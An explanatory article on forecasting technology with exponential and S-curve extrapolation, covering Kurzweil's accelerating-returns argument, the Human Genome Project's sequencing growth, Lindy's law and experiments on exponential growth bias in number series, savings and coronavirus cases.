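# Extrapolating exponential technology trends from small present capabilities

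## How the argument from exponential growth runs

Forecasters usually predict what a technology will do in ten or twenty years by extrapolating from what it does now and how fast it has been changing. The forecast depends heavily on whether they assume the technology will improve by the same amount each year or by the same percentage. A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on this difference. It holds that a system that seems about as clever as an insect today may reach human ability fairly soon because the technology behind it grows exponentially, and that people don't expect this because they extrapolate in straight lines.

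The argument's best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he describes an "intuitive linear view", which assumes that progress will continue at its current rate, and a "historical exponential view", in which the rate keeps rising. He argues that the record of technology supports the exponential view, and that neglecting it is the most important mistake forecasters make.

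### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every equal period, and exponentially when every equal period multiplies it by the same factor. Linear extrapolation is the projection that each future period will add as much as the last one did. The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time T and a starting size N₀, the size after a time t is

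N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

The table follows two quantities that both start at 1. One gains 1 every year and the other doubles every year.

| Year | Adds 1 a year | Doubles every year | Logarithm (base 10) of the doubling quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.01 |

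The two quantities are equal after one year, but after ten the doubling one is 93 times the other. The last column gives the doubling quantity's position on a logarithmic scale, a chart axis on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 2 takes up as much of that axis as the step from 512 to 1,024, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show 1,024, the first five years look almost flat.

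Kurzweil attributes the linear view partly to the fact that a short piece of an exponential curve is nearly straight. People's memories come mostly from the recent past, so they project the slope they have just lived through. How long exponential growth takes to produce large changes depends on its doubling time, and Kurzweil also warns against expecting them too soon. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), his book-length version of the argument, gives the example of the stock-market bubble of 1997–2000, when investors bid up Internet and telecommunications shares far beyond what even exponential growth could justify.

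### From 1% to 100%

The formula also gives the time a quantity needs to get from one level to another. It is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between them:

time = T × log₂(target ÷ present level).

A quantity at 1% of its target must grow 100-fold to reach it, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). If the quantity doubles every year, that takes less than seven years. If it doubles every ten years, it takes about 66. Predicting the date therefore requires knowing the doubling time as well as the current percentage.

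In the case with yearly doubling, the quantity rose from 0.5% to 1% over the past year. A linear forecaster would expect it to keep rising by half a percentage point a year and take 198 years to cover the remaining 99 points.

Kurzweil illustrates the argument with a parable about a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes away for a few weeks. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

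The same arithmetic makes the exact starting level less important than one might expect. A quantity at 0.01% of its target is a hundred times smaller than one at 1% of the same target, but only about 6.6 doublings behind. Kurzweil relies on this when he estimates the computing capacity of the human brain. He writes that even an error of several factors of ten would move his predicted dates by relatively few years, and he counts a factor of 100 in the cost of computing as about six years.

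### Why Kurzweil expects exponential growth

Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to feedback. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so better tools bring faster improvement. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short restatement of the argument, he writes, "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive."

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model of this for computing. Let V be computer power per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself:

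dW/dt = kW, which gives W(t) = W₀e^(kt).

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ k, or about 0.69 ÷ k. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that twice the computing power yields new design knowledge twice as fast. Kurzweil then adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the growth faster than exponential. The common argument about AI needs only a constant doubling time.

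Kurzweil extends the idea from computers to technology as a whole, and holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of work at the current pace, but replied that this work would be done in 25 calendar years. By the same reasoning, the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress. Both figures follow if progress runs throughout each decade at the rate reached by its end: ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the hundred years of work take about 30 years, and the century holds closer to 15,000 years of progress. These results are less dramatic than his, but still far from a linear projection.

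Kurzweil's predictions for AI are correspondingly early. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and he puts the merger of human and machine intelligence, which he calls the Singularity, at 2045.

### The genome example

One of Kurzweil's favourite illustrations is the Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990 and was scheduled to take fifteen years. It aimed to read the sequence of the roughly three billion bases, or chemical "letters", in human DNA.

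Kurzweil has told the story of the Human Genome Project in several ways. In the online text of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), critics observe that the project would take thousands of years at its early scanning speed, yet it finishes slightly ahead of schedule. The essay first went online in March 2001, two years before the project ended, so he must have revised that passage later. In his 2005 book, he describes biochemists who in 1990 had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take "a century, if not longer". The two versions are compatible, since one ten-thousandth a year means 10,000 years at a constant rate, and the estimate of a century makes a generous allowance for better machines. In the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the sceptics feel vindicated at year ten. He gave Fortune the neatest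 version, in which the project was 1% complete after seven years and the completed share then doubled every year for seven more.

Kurzweil doesn't say who predicted that the Human Genome Project would take thousands of years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* records a vaguer objection from the project's opponents, who argued that biologists lacked the technology to finish in a reasonable time. Some doubts about the schedule remained in 1998. Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?* describes a bet two researchers made that year on how much of the sequence would exist at the end of 2005, when they disagreed about whether a date seven years away would hold.

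If the finished share of the human genome had started at one ten-thousandth in 1990 and doubled every year, it would have reached 1.3% in 1997, 2.6% in 1998, 5% in 1999 and 82% in 2003. Actual sequencing ran ahead of that curve in the late 1990s. By October 1998 laboratories had finished about 6% of the sequence. The following September the project's leader, Francis Collins, counted 428.6 million finished bases, or 14% of three billion (*The Sequence of the Human Genome*, 1999). About two years later he put the finished share at 55%, as Maher reported in *A Flood in Genomics*. The share had doubled a little over three times in about three years.

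So yearly doubling describes the main sequencing years well. The details in the popular versions are less accurate. If only 1% had been done after seven years, the total would have had to grow sixfold in the eighth to reach the recorded 6%. A sceptic at year ten would have had a poor case, because the rough draft was ready in June 2000, according to *Research Goals*, a Human Genome Project page from the US Department of Energy, which helped to run the project.

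The end date is correct if "finished" means that nearly all of the gene-containing part of the genome had been sequenced. The DOE Human Genome Project gives April 2003 as the date when researchers had finished 99% of that part to the required accuracy, ahead of the original target of 2005. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, an independent tally last updated in 2006, gives the finished share of the whole genome as 92.3%, based on the genome size that scientists had estimated in the 1990s.

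The doublings in this example came in part from a decision to speed up, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it. Laboratories could finish about 90 million bases a year in October 1998 and more than 1,400 million by November 2002, again about one doubling a year. Collins credits new sequencing machines, automation, better organisation of large-scale work and a change of scientific approach in 1999. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, recalled that the centres had to scale up because of the 1998 total, which he put at a "disappointing" 10%.

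The project also started slowly because much of its early work went into maps of the genome, completed in 1994 and 1998, before sequencing became its main task. Even without exponential growth, a straight line through the early sequencing totals would have misled a forecaster.

The finished genome sequence also did not deliver everything people wanted from it. Kurzweil himself says that the amount of genetic data doubled each year, but that completing the sequence only began the "even more daunting" process of understanding it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a critical piece on Kurzweil, cites reporting that little of the promised medical benefit had appeared ten years after the first draft.

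### The animal scale and the three premises

AI has no known total to measure progress against, as genome sequencing did, so nobody can say what percentage of human intelligence a program has. People usually use an animal scale instead, which ranks a machine by the animal it is said to match, such as an insect, a mouse or a human. Kurzweil makes a related comparison between the slow growth of mammal brains and the yearly doubling of computer capacity, though he cautions that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence.

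Suppose, purely for illustration, that an insect has one-millionth of human ability and a mouse has one-thousandth. A machine at insect level is then about twenty doublings from human level, which would take about twenty years if its ability doubled every year, or forty if it doubled every two years. When the machine reaches mouse level, half of the doublings and half of the time have passed, but it still has only a tenth of one percent of human ability, so observers who judge by its current level will think that almost nothing has happened.

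For this to work as a forecast, three things have to be true:

1. There is a common scale on which AI systems and animals both have a place, and distances on it have a definite size. A bare ranking won't do, because nobody can count the doublings between "insect" and "mouse" without numbers for both.
2. The quantity on that scale grows exponentially. It multiplies by the same factor in equal periods, so that it has a doubling time.
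3. The growth lasts long enough to cover the remaining distance. That means about 6.6 doublings from 1% of the target, and twenty from one-millionth.

Critics have attacked the argument at each of these points. Some deny that the scale is real, arguing that animals and machines have different mixtures of abilities that no single number can rank. Others object that the indicator, the quantity researchers measure, is not the capability they care about. Kurzweil concedes part of this when he calls brain-equivalent hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. A third group expects growth to level off, as it does when rabbits reach a new habitat and run out of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts exponentially, slows and stops at a ceiling, but he expects a new technology to take over each time.

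## What growth curves can and cannot tell a forecaster

The growth of a technology so far rarely shows whether it is on an exponential or on the early part of an S-curve, because the formulas for the two curves give similar values early on.

### Three formulas

With a starting size N₀ and a gain of a per period, linear growth is

N(t) = N₀ + at.

Exponential growth with a doubling time T is, as before,

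N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

The logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, begins with the same doublings but has a ceiling K:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀) × 2^(−t/T)).

(In the logistic formula, N₀ is the starting value of the exponential that the S-curve follows at first. The S-curve itself starts very slightly lower.)

Logistic growth uses up its own room. Its speed at any moment is

dN/dt = (ln 2 ÷ T) × N × (1 − N/K),

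where the last bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then slows as the bracket approaches zero. Epidemics often behave like this, because each infected person infects others until few people remain to catch the disease.

The next table shows the two series from the previous section, one growing by 1 a year and the other doubling yearly, alongside an S-curve that also doubles yearly at first but has a ceiling of 1,000.

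| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve's share of its ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 113 | 11% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

By year 5 the linear projection is too low by a factor of about five, whether the exponential or the S-curve is right. Those two curves still agree to within about 3% at that point, but by year 15 the exponential is 34 times higher than the S-curve.

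### Early data and the ceiling

The gap between the two curves has a simple formula. If the exponential has reached the value E, the S-curve stands at E ÷ (1 + E/K), so the exponential is higher by the factor 1 + E/K. Write x for the share of its ceiling that the S-curve has reached. The same factor is then

1 ÷ (1 − x).

The ratio of an exponential to a logistic S-curve with the same early growth is 1.01 when the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, 1.11 at 10% and 2 at 50%. So a technology can go through almost all of its early doublings while the two curves stay within a few percent of each other.

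In practice the exponential and the S-curve are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 1.025 years matches the S-curve in years 0 and 7 and stays within 6% of it in between, a difference often smaller than the error in measurements of technology.

The height of the ceiling is also hard to find. In year 7, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 113, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 is at 126. A modest error in the data would hide this difference, even though one curve will end up ten times as high as the other.

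*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting theory and practice, describes lookup tables that give the uncertainty in a fitted logistic curve, based on how much of the S-curve the data cover and how large the errors in the data are. The survey also warns that the fitted curve levels off "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, whatever program does the fitting. When a forecaster fits an S-curve to early data, the method itself may therefore place the ceiling just above the latest point.

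*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations demographers repeatedly made this prediction about falling birth rates, as did a series of energy outlooks about the growth of solar power. The essay's leading example is an S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to AI data in early 2026. Because the essay selects failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but it does show that knowing a ceiling exists is little help in predicting when growth will level off.

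### Errors in the doubling time

Even a forecaster who is right to expect exponential growth needs to know the doubling time, and an error in it compounds. Suppose one analyst estimates seven months and another four. They expect the following growth:

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
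| 6 years | 1,248-fold | 262,144-fold |

The analysts' forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of 210 after six. An error in the starting level matters less, because overestimating the present size by a factor of two makes every later estimate too high by the same factor.

Forecasts of when a quantity will reach a given level are less sensitive to the assumed doubling time than forecasts of how large it will be on a given date. The twenty doublings between the hypothetical insect and human level take 6.7 years at four months each and 11.7 years at seven. The two analysts therefore disagree by five years about the date, which is a lot, but much less than they disagree about how large the quantity will be six years from now.

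A forecast that multiplies several growth rates can be wrong about any of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after allowing for better algorithms. It multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10, giving a ten-billion-fold increase over ten years. The rounding makes the ten-year total 3.2 times smaller. The paper also cites an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the total 1,024 times larger if used in place of 3. Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty compounds.

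Forecasting is harder when one exponential speeds progress up and another slows it down. AI may add to the effort that goes into research while each advance takes more effort than the last. If, for illustration, the available effort grows by 50% a year and the effort needed per advance grows by 40%, the pace of advance doubles in about ten years. If the effort needed per advance grows by 60% instead, the pace roughly halves over the same period. A forecaster would have to measure both rates quite precisely just to know whether progress will speed up or slow down.

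### One S-curve after another

A technology can keep improving after one of its techniques reaches its ceiling. Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection this way, and the arithmetic supports him as long as new techniques keep coming. In the next table, a new technique arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each technique follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of one year, and the total is the sum of their contributions.

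| Year | A (ceiling 10) | B (ceiling 100) | C (ceiling 1,000) | D (ceiling 10,000) | Total | Total if D never arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 620 | 610 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 5,000 | 6,109 | 1,109 |

The total grows about tenfold a decade, doubling roughly every three years, although none of the individual techniques grows like that. More generally, if the ceiling rises by a factor of q every d years, the total's doubling time settles at d ÷ log₂ q. The growth is uneven. Here the total a little more than doubles between years 15 and 20, then more than quadruples in the next five years.

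If technique D never arrives, growth stops at about 1,100. Someone looking at the total in year 25 would have almost no warning of this, because the total is 610 without D and 620 with it. It would be better to look for D itself in laboratories and early products.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the history of the air speed record as three or four generations of technology. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood there since. The essay attributes the halt partly to the limits of the engine and partly to the lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. A forecaster could not have predicted from physics alone that no successor was coming.

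*S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* notes that the S-shaped pattern appears in historical research, industry case studies and analyses of news articles, though it also warns that innovation research is notoriously poor in quality. Agreement between these methods is some evidence that the pattern is common, but it doesn't show when the next curve will begin.

A technology can also advance through many small improvements instead of a few large replacements. According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms came from incremental changes, and breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, contributed less. If each improvement multiplies performance, a steady supply of them produces exponential growth. For example, ten improvements of 7% each in a year nearly double performance (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). This growth should be smoother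 than growth from a few large replacements, because no single improvement matters much. Sustaining it at the same rate still requires ten more 7% improvements every year.

### The choice of unit

Whether growth is linear or exponential also depends on the unit. When a quantity grows exponentially, the number of digits needed to write it down grows linearly, by one digit for every 3.3 doublings. Conversely, if y grows by 1 a year, 2^y doubles every year. Any quantity that keeps rising can be made linear or exponential by a suitable rescaling.

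For example, suppose a machine matches an insect in year 0 and a mouse in year 10, and a forecaster wants to know when it will match a human.

| Insect, mouse and human as numbers | Curve | Human level in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | linear | year 20 |
| 0.000001, 0.001, 1 | exponential | year 20 |
| 0.000001, 0.001, 1 | linear | about year 10,000 |
| 0.0001, 0.1, 1 | exponential | year 13 |

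All four forecasts fit the same two observations. The linear and exponential forecasts for year 20 are the same forecast in different units, since in both the step from mouse to human is as large as the step from insect to mouse. The other two forecasts differ in the size of the step from mouse to human, and calling the machine's progress exponential does not establish how large that step is.

A claim of exponential growth is meaningful only if the unit defines "twice as much" independently of the trend. Kilometres per hour, dollars, finished DNA bases and counts of Internet hosts (computers registered as connected to the network) all meet this condition. Test scores usually don't, because a student who scores 80% has not shown twice the ability of one who scores 40%. Scores also have to level off at 100%, even if ability keeps growing.

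In AI, it is hard to forecast the capability people care about from a well-defined input such as compute. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. If each new step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute adds one step a year. If capability is proportional to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. A forecaster can't tell from compute data alone which of these will happen, because the answer depends on the measure of capability.

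### How long a trend of unknown cause will last

A forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend can still use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. Under Lindy's law, something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version with exact probabilities in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

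Gott assumes that the observer comes across the trend at an ordinary moment in its life. Let t be the trend's age and L its total lifetime, which nobody knows yet. The fraction t/L is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within a further time x if L is at most t + x, which means that t/L is at least t/(t + x). The chance of that is

1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x).

One rule gives a trend that has lasted t years an x/(t + x) chance of ending within the next x years. When x equals t, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule to AI, counting the current era of rapid progress from 2019. That makes the trend seven years old, with a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years.

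The rule also gives the chance that growth will last as long as the argument from the animal scale requires. If a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, the chance that it keeps doubling for the 6.6 more years needed to go from 1% to 100% is 7/13.6, or 51%. Starting from one-millionth, it needs about twenty more years, and the chance is 7/27, or 26%.

According to the essay, the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the 22% chance of it ending within two years is correct only if seven years is the median. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and mean remaining lifetime can't both equal the trend's current age. If the median equals the age, the mean is infinite, because a small chance of an extremely long life dominates it. If the mean does, the chance of the trend ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

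Ord also derives the rule without Gott's random moment. Suppose a trend has a constant chance k of ending per unit of time, but nobody knows k, and every value from zero up to some maximum M is equally likely. The probability of surviving to time t, averaged over all those values, is

(1 − e^(−Mt)) ÷ Mt,

which is close to 1/(Mt) once Mt is large. A trend that has reached age t therefore survives a further x with probability t/(t + x), as before. The trend has not become sturdier with age. Its survival is simply evidence that k was low all along.

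Critics of the rule object mostly to how people apply it. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's assumption describes a whole collection of things of different ages. An observer who knows the age of one of them has to forecast from prior beliefs about lifetimes, after ruling out any shorter than that age. Gott's formula follows only if those beliefs make a lifetime L likely in proportion to 1/L², which favours no particular length of time. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and shouldn't be used otherwise.

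He proposed a test with 24 dogs owned by members of his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 at odds of two to one that it would not live to twice its age. Under the rule, each dog had a one-half chance of living that long. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, answers that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the rule should work for a dog picked at random.

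Gott's own tests fit that reply. His 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, he counts 295 successes, 17 failures and one undecided case, assuming that no leader still in office will stay past the age of 100. But a range that wide is easy to hit. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about two months to 273 years. Ord adds that guesses can be too high exactly as often as too low and still be very wrong, as they are when someone guesses that each person will live for as many more years as they have already lived.

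AI forecasters are closer to Caves's position than to Gott's, since they know the trend's age. They may also have picked the trend because it recently became impressive, in which case they are not observing it at a random moment. Gott himself would not apply his rule at a wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin. The age also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. Genewein and colleagues write that computing power per dollar has been rising for six decades. If AI progress is part of that trend, the chance under Gott's rule that it ends within two years is 2/62, or 3%, compared with 22% for a trend that began in 2019.

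Forecasters should use what they know about the mechanism behind a trend, as soon as they know anything about it, instead of Lindy's law. In the late stages of the Human Genome Project, the finished share of the sequence had been doubling yearly for about three years when it reached 55%. Under Lindy's law, the doubling had a 25% chance of ending within a year, but it had to end within eleven months because less than one doubling remained before 100%. For an epidemic, the useful facts are how fast the disease spreads, how soon patients recover and how many people can still catch it.

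Partial knowledge also helps a forecaster. Gott gives three 95% ranges for how much longer Bill Clinton would remain US president after 27 May 1993. Using only Clinton's time in office so far, the range is 3 to 4,953 days. The terms of earlier presidents narrow it to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules narrows it to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 days.

### Kurzweil's feedback equations

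Kurzweil's feedback model offers a mechanism for technological growth. In its simple form, knowledge W of how to build computers raises computing power, which in turn adds to knowledge, so that

dW/dt = kW

and knowledge grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil also lets the resources that people spend on computing grow exponentially, at a rate r, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to them:

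dW/dt = ke^(rt)W.

The solution, with W₀ as the starting value, is

W = W₀ exp[(k ÷ r) × (e^(rt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, after fifty years it reaches 148 under a simple exponential, but about five billion if resources grow at 5% a year.

Both results depend on the assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to the knowledge that already exists. To see how much, replace W on the right-hand side of the first equation with a power of W:

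dW/dt = kW^a.

The next table starts W at 1, sets k at 0.1 a year and keeps resources constant.

| Exponent a | Kind of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 6 |
| ½ | quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite since year 10 |

Growth is exponential only if the exponent is exactly 1. Below 1, existing knowledge still helps, but with diminishing returns, and the doubling time keeps getting longer. Above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

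Kurzweil considers an exponent of 1 conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit design, a better processor layout and a faster algorithm each raise computing power by its own factor. This supports the link from knowledge to computing power, but gives less support to the link back, which requires twice the computing power to produce discoveries twice as fast. If discoveries get harder to make, the exponent can fall below 1 even though each one still multiplies performance.

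A forecaster may not be able to infer the exponent from past growth either. With an exponent of ½ and resources that grow at 5% a year, the equation gives W = e^(0.1t), the same curve as an exponent of 1 with constant resources. Rising spending makes up for diminishing returns when the exponent is ½, while knowledge grows in proportion to its current level when the exponent is 1. The difference would appear only when spending stopped growing, because growth would then slow to quadratic if the exponent were ½ but stay exponential if it were 1.

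Kurzweil rejects exponents above 1 for the long run because they imply infinite knowledge, which he finds hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He instead adds a smaller boost, proportional to W ln W, for the benefit people gain from being networked. This again gives a double exponential, which he says matches the historical data. Genewein and colleagues take hyperbolic growth more seriously as a possible result of AI systems improving AI research. They expect friction to bend it into an S-curve long before the date when it would become infinite, though nobody yet knows at what point.

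## Experiments on how people extrapolate growth

Part of Kurzweil's argument is that people extrapolate in straight lines. Psychologists and economists have tested this since the 1970s. They use the term exponential growth bias for the tendency to underestimate how large something growing exponentially will become. Most people in their experiments show this bias, often by a wide margin. However, "thinking linearly" describes the bias only roughly, and people who expect growth to slow down aren't necessarily showing it.

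### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people yearly figures such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the figure would be five years later. Each number is about 2.72 times the previous one, so continuing the series exponentially gives 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave a figure less than half the correct one, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

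A linear extrapolation repeats the last yearly gain of 93 and reaches only 613. Wagenaar and Sagaria concluded that people were multiplying, but by too small a factor. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, their formula for the factor that people apply is

αe^(βb).

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the early results, in which α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and arrive at about 400. If α is 1.1, they arrive at about 650. Both answers are close to the linear one, but participants who gave a figure for each year in turn used the same multiplier at every step rather than adding a fixed amount. The formula may still be what Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition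 and exponential growth*, call an as-if model, one that predicts people's answers without describing how they reach them.

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people extrapolate better with more data. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden series of three, five or seven figures that covered the same range, for instance from 3 to 148. The students had 20 seconds for each problem and estimated the value after the same length of time again. The table gives typical answers for the series from 3 to 148, calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the data. The polynomial is the simplest formula in powers of time that passes through every figure shown.

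| Figures shown | Typical answer | Linear extrapolation | Simplest polynomial | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 780 | 404 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 520 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 580 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

Students' answers got worse when they saw more figures. Those who saw five or seven typically guessed lower than even a linear extrapolation. This is evidence against the psychologist Jones's suggestion that people fit the simplest polynomial, because more figures should then have raised their answers. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth from the first few differences between figures, which are smaller when the figures are closer together. The students also used nearly the same multiplier however fast the series grew, since β was close to zero in all three conditions.

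In experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond, like the lily pads in Kurzweil's parable. People still underestimated the growth and again did worse when they saw more stages of it.

People do much better with falling series. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that about a quarter of participants gave statistically correct answers when the numbers decreased. In a falling series, the differences between the earliest numbers are the largest, so this result fits the idea that people look at those differences. It also suggests that people might judge progress in computing better from the falling cost of a calculation than from the rising number of calculations per dollar.

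### Compound interest

Participants given a number series have to work out that the growth is exponential. Questions about compound interest avoid this by stating the growth rate.

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) gave 96 college students 32 such questions and no calculators. One randomly chosen answer earned up to $25, or nothing if it was 50% off. They scored each student on a scale from 0, for perceiving exponential growth as linear, to 1, for perceiving it correctly. The average was 0.65, which they interpret as missing two-thirds of the effect of compounding.

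Before the paid round, the students said how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67, but the average offer was $5.70. 86% of the students overrated their own ability, and the worst estimators tended to overrate it most. The students also offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their results.

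The bias extends beyond students. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, studied a sample representative of the US population and classed about a third of people as fully biased, meaning that they treated compound interest as simple interest. A fully biased person would expect $1,000 invested at 7% for 40 years to grow to $3,800, when it would actually grow to about $15,000. A simple graphical intervention did not reduce the bias.

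Most participants in an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) likewise expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years. Overlooking compounding may not fully explain why such estimates are too low, though. Timmons and McGowan (2024) describe a tendency to underestimate straightforward accumulation too, so people might guess too low even if their savings earned no interest.

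Outside the laboratory, Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more, save less and prefer shorter-term loans and investments, after controlling for many other household characteristics. This evidence is mostly correlational, but Levy and Tasoff cite a stronger test. More biased borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the gap narrowed after a law required lenders to disclose the annual rate.

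The two studies differ on whether more biased people seek more help. Stango and Zinman report that more biased households use financial advice more and benefit more from it. In Levy and Tasoff's experiment, the students who most needed the correct answer undervalued it most. Households choosing an adviser may know from experience that they handle money badly, while the students received no feedback during the experiment that could have shown them their errors.

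### Coronavirus cases

During the pandemic, psychologists could test the bias on growth that people were living through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with American participants, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

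In their first experiment, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did, so the guesses probably reflected what people had heard and believed about the virus as well as how they reason about growth.

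The next experiment tested a three-sentence instruction. It warned participants that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and told them that the number doubled every three days. Their guesses then curved upwards more, closer to the real figures. But the control group was not told the doubling time, so the improvement may have come from that information, the warning or both.

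The last experiment avoids this problem, because every participant learned both the current number of cases and the doubling time. They estimated the number 15 days ahead, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Half answered directly. The others first estimated the number at four points along the way, three days apart, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as large as those of the first group. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from how they worked out the answer. The warning and the intermediate steps each increased support for social distancing.

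Intermediate steps did not help in the 1975 experiment. A likely reason is that Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to infer the growth factor and applied the same wrong one at each step, while Lammers and colleagues' participants knew the factor and only had to double the last number.

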